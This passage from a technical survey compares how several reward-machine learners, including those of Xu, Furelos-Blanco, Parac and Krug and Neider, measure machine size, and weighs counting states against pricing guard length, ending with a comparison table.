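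Krug and Neider tested two tasks in a grid of 15 by 11 cells, the same tasks in a continuous version, and a modified Mountain Car task with three stages. When they supplied the guards, the learner found a machine with one state fewer than the environment's. The environment's machine had a final state after the last reward, but the episode ended there, so the state was unnecessary. The last edge of the learned machine was a self-loop in the grid and led to a different state in the continuous version. This difference didn't change the number of states or affect any episode.

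With templates, the learner recovered the right behaviour in the grid. In the continuous version, some borders were slightly wrong, such as 4.9999498 instead of 5. Agents performed optimally in the grids and well, but not optimally, in the continuous environments. Krug and Neider don't report the value of f, the effect of changing it or how long the solver took.

### Guards about whole sets of objects

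Ardon and colleagues introduced first-order reward machines in 2025. Krug and Neider write that these machines can generalise over properties of objects and express conditions about whole sets of objects. They therefore often need fewer states than ordinary reward machines, which makes learning faster. They still need a labelling function, and the experiments used only small, discrete environments.

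A richer guard language can reduce both the number of literals and the number of states. "All ten lights are on" takes ten literals over propositions but one condition if guards can use "every light". "Visit all ten checkpoints in any order" takes 2^10 = 1,024 states over propositions that report only the agent's current checkpoint, because the machine must track which checkpoints the agent has visited. If the labels also record the visited checkpoints, a guard can test "every checkpoint visited", and two states are enough. This moves the memory from the machine to the labels, so the task as a whole isn't simpler.

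The same caution applies to Krug and Neider's machines. If one learner had a more powerful vocabulary than another, we can tell little from their state counts about which found the simpler description.

### Changing only the measure

The fairest comparison would run one learner several times with the same traces, guards and limits, changing only what it minimises. The budget experiment by Parac and colleagues comes close, but it varies the weight of an unexplained trace relative to a rule and leaves the weight of a state relative to an edge or a literal unchanged. Their comparison with ISA doesn't isolate the effect of the measure either, because ISA also treats noisy labels differently.

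Furelos-Blanco and colleagues study how the traces, symmetry breaking and restrictions on the automaton affect learning. The restrictions change which automata the learner may consider, but not how it ranks them. Xu and colleagues measure size only by the number of states, as do Krug and Neider. None of these experiments therefore shows how often a different measure of size would change the result on traces from real tasks.

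### The case for counting states first

A researcher can check whether a learner has found the minimum number of states, because that number doesn't depend on how anyone writes the guards. Checking for the minimum rule length is possible only after someone has fixed the vocabulary and decided how much each kind of rule adds to the length.

This advantage is smaller in practice because the minimum also depends on limits such as κ and f, the rules about rewards and final states, and which traces the agent has recorded.

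The number of states also affects how much computation training takes. In OfficeWorld, with 108 cells and four actions, a table of value estimates has 432 entries for each machine state. JIRP updates the tables for all machine states after every step, so each additional state adds work throughout training. In continuous environments, Krug and Neider use a separate neural network for each state. Making a guard longer adds no table entries or networks.

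The saving from having fewer states depends on the learning method. Parac and colleagues use one network for all states and give it the probability of being in each, so with 64 units in the first layer, another state adds about 64 weights. JIRP updates every state's table from the same experience, so an extra state adds computation but does not require a separate episode for each update.

Having fewer states can even make a task harder to learn. A machine with a state for "has coffee" can give the agent a small reward for getting the coffee. If the machine reacts only to the light and the radio at the end, it has no intermediate stage to reward. Agents learned the Coffee task faster when Parac and colleagues added rewards for intermediate stages.

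### The case for putting a price on guards

An extra edge can also remove this benefit. Parac and colleagues base the small rewards on each state's distance from accept, measured in edges. Their handwritten Coffee machine has a direct edge from u0 to accept, for a cell that contains both coffee and the office, so u0 and u1 are both one edge from accept. With their discount factor of 0.99, picking up coffee changes the agent's reward by −0.03, the same as doing nothing in u0.

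Without the direct edge, u0 is two edges from accept, and picking up coffee gives a reward of 0.97. The machine's rule length also falls from 20 to 14. Both machines have four states, so minimising only the number of states does not favour the shorter one. But the shorter machine would be wrong if coffee and the office could share a cell.

The direct edge causes another problem with noisy sensors. If the coffee and office sensors can both be wrong, every step carries a small chance that the agent seems to have finished the task from u0, and these chances add up over an episode. In a test with noise in the coffee, office and decoration sensors, Prob-IRM's learned machine did better than the handwritten one. Parac and colleagues explain that probability built up more slowly at the accept state in the learned machine, so fewer episodes ended by mistake.

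Readability is a more obvious reason to prefer short guards. A person can check "coffee, then office" at a glance, but not a table with 512 entries or a state with 100 inequalities. Krug and Neider present their guards as a readable way for users to understand the task, yet they round the numbers in one learned machine to make its diagram clearer. A penalty on guard size might have led the solver to use fewer inequalities, but it wouldn't have changed 4.9999498 to 5 unless the penalty also favoured round numbers.

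Short guards also generalise to labels the agent hasn't seen, but not always as the designer wanted, as we saw with the lenient and strict Coffee machines.

Examples of sequences that can't occur could help with some of these errors. Parac and colleagues describe a method by Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024) that searches for sequences, up to a chosen length, that a candidate machine accepts but the environment can't produce. It adds them as negative examples and learns again, repeating until none are left. A longer limit catches more errors, but the right length is hard to choose because it depends on the task. The method works whether the learner counts states or literals.

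### The learners side by side

The table lists each learner's input, what it minimises and what it leaves to the user. "Solver's choice" means the result depends on which of several equally good machines the program happens to find.

| Learner | Input letters | Guards | Minimises | Limits set by hand | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, exact version | Whole labels | None (table) | States | None on size | Solver's choice |
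| Xu and colleagues, as tested | Whole labels | None (table) | No exact minimum; merges states while the traces fit | None on size | Order of merging |
| Furelos-Blanco and colleagues | Whole labels | Conjunctions, with parallel edges for "or" | States, then rule length | κ | Solver's choice among rule sets of equal length |
| Parac and colleagues | Labels drawn from probabilities | Conjunctions | Rule length plus penalties for unexplained traces | 10 states, κ = 1, rule lengths, penalty budget | Current machine stays unless a new one scores better |
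| Krug and Neider, given guards | Coordinates | Formulas from the user's list | States | The list | Solver's choice |
| Krug and Neider, templates | Coordinates | Boxes and their outsides | States | f and the type of template | Solver's choice |
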